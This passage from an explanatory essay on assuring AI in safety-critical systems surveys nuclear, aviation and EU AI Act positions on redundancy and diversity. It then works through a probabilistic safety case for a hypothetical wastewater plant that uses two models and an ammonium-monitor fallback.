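Nuclear regulators have the most explicit position on diversity. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation generally does not accept a claim that a common cause will defeat a redundant or diverse system less than once in 100,000 demands. It judges this to be the best figure that data and analysis can support for a simple system, and the limit may be worse for a complex or novel one. If a plant needs higher reliability, the regulator expects at least two independent safety measures. The Littlewood–Rushby example happens to reach the same figure, so even a very good argument for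 a single protection system could justify little more in Britain. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects applicants to analyse whether a shared software fault could disable their digital protection. If it could, the commission has traditionally expected a different means of protection, but since 2023 it has also accepted risk-based arguments for other solutions.

In aviation, EASA consulted from November 2025 to February 2026 on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA's work on AI concentrates on "learning assurance", or evidence about the data, the training and how well the model generalises, so it is closer to Salay and Czarnecki's approach. The ASTM practice on bounding an aircraft's behaviour is closer to Bloomfield and Rushby's.

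Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, but the article doesn't require the redundant parts to differ. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (National Law Review, July 2026). The Act lists safety components in the supply of water as a high-risk use but does not mention wastewater, so the invented plant may not be covered.

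### A safety argument for the plant

Suppose the works runs the high stage whenever either model or the ammonium monitor selects it, and an alarm calls the operators if ammonium is still rising an hour after the monitor selects the high stage. The safety case has to show that the works is unlikely to exceed its permit limit. The case could rest on five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt left open |
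|---|---|---|
| On known kinds of sewage, both models are wrong in about 0.10% of intervals | Joint test log, weighted to match the plant's inputs | The hard intervals come from a small number of nights |
| If both are wrong, the monitor starts the high stage in time | Threshold calculation, inspection of the whole program, regular tests of the sensor and blowers | The 1% chance of a remaining flaw is a judgement, and grease may block the sensor |
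| The high stage supplies enough air | Measurements at the highest recorded load | They assume healthy bacteria and no inflow that bypasses the sensors |
| If air is not enough, the operators hold the sewage back in time | Alarm records and timed drills | They had nearly four hours with the solvent but would have half an hour with the tanker |
| Unseen kinds of surprise take up about 0.06% of operating time | Log of 200 surprises, 12 of them the only one of their kind | Nobody logged the surprises that nobody noticed |

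For known kinds of sewage within the stated conditions, the pair of models is channel A and the monitor with its fallback is channel B. The chance that both channels fail in a random interval is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.00001, about one interval in three years. If the sensor is also out of order 0.5% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the sewage, the limit rises to 0.000015.

The cautious assumption for unseen kinds is that everything fails. That adds 0.0006, so the total is also about 0.0006, or 21 to 22 intervals a year. If unseen kinds make up 9% of surprises instead of 6%, the total is about 32 intervals a year. A claim of one interval in three years would be true only for sewage the engineers already know, so they should give the regulator the larger figures and state separately how much comes from tested conditions and how much from the estimate of surprises.

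Reducing the chance of a flaw in the monitor from 1% to 0.1% would lower the calculated total by less than 2%. If the operators could hold back the sewage in time during half of the unseen events, the total would fall by almost half. The works should therefore fund a storage tank and night-time drills before more analysis of the monitor. It should also reopen the safety case whenever a new factory connects to the sewer.
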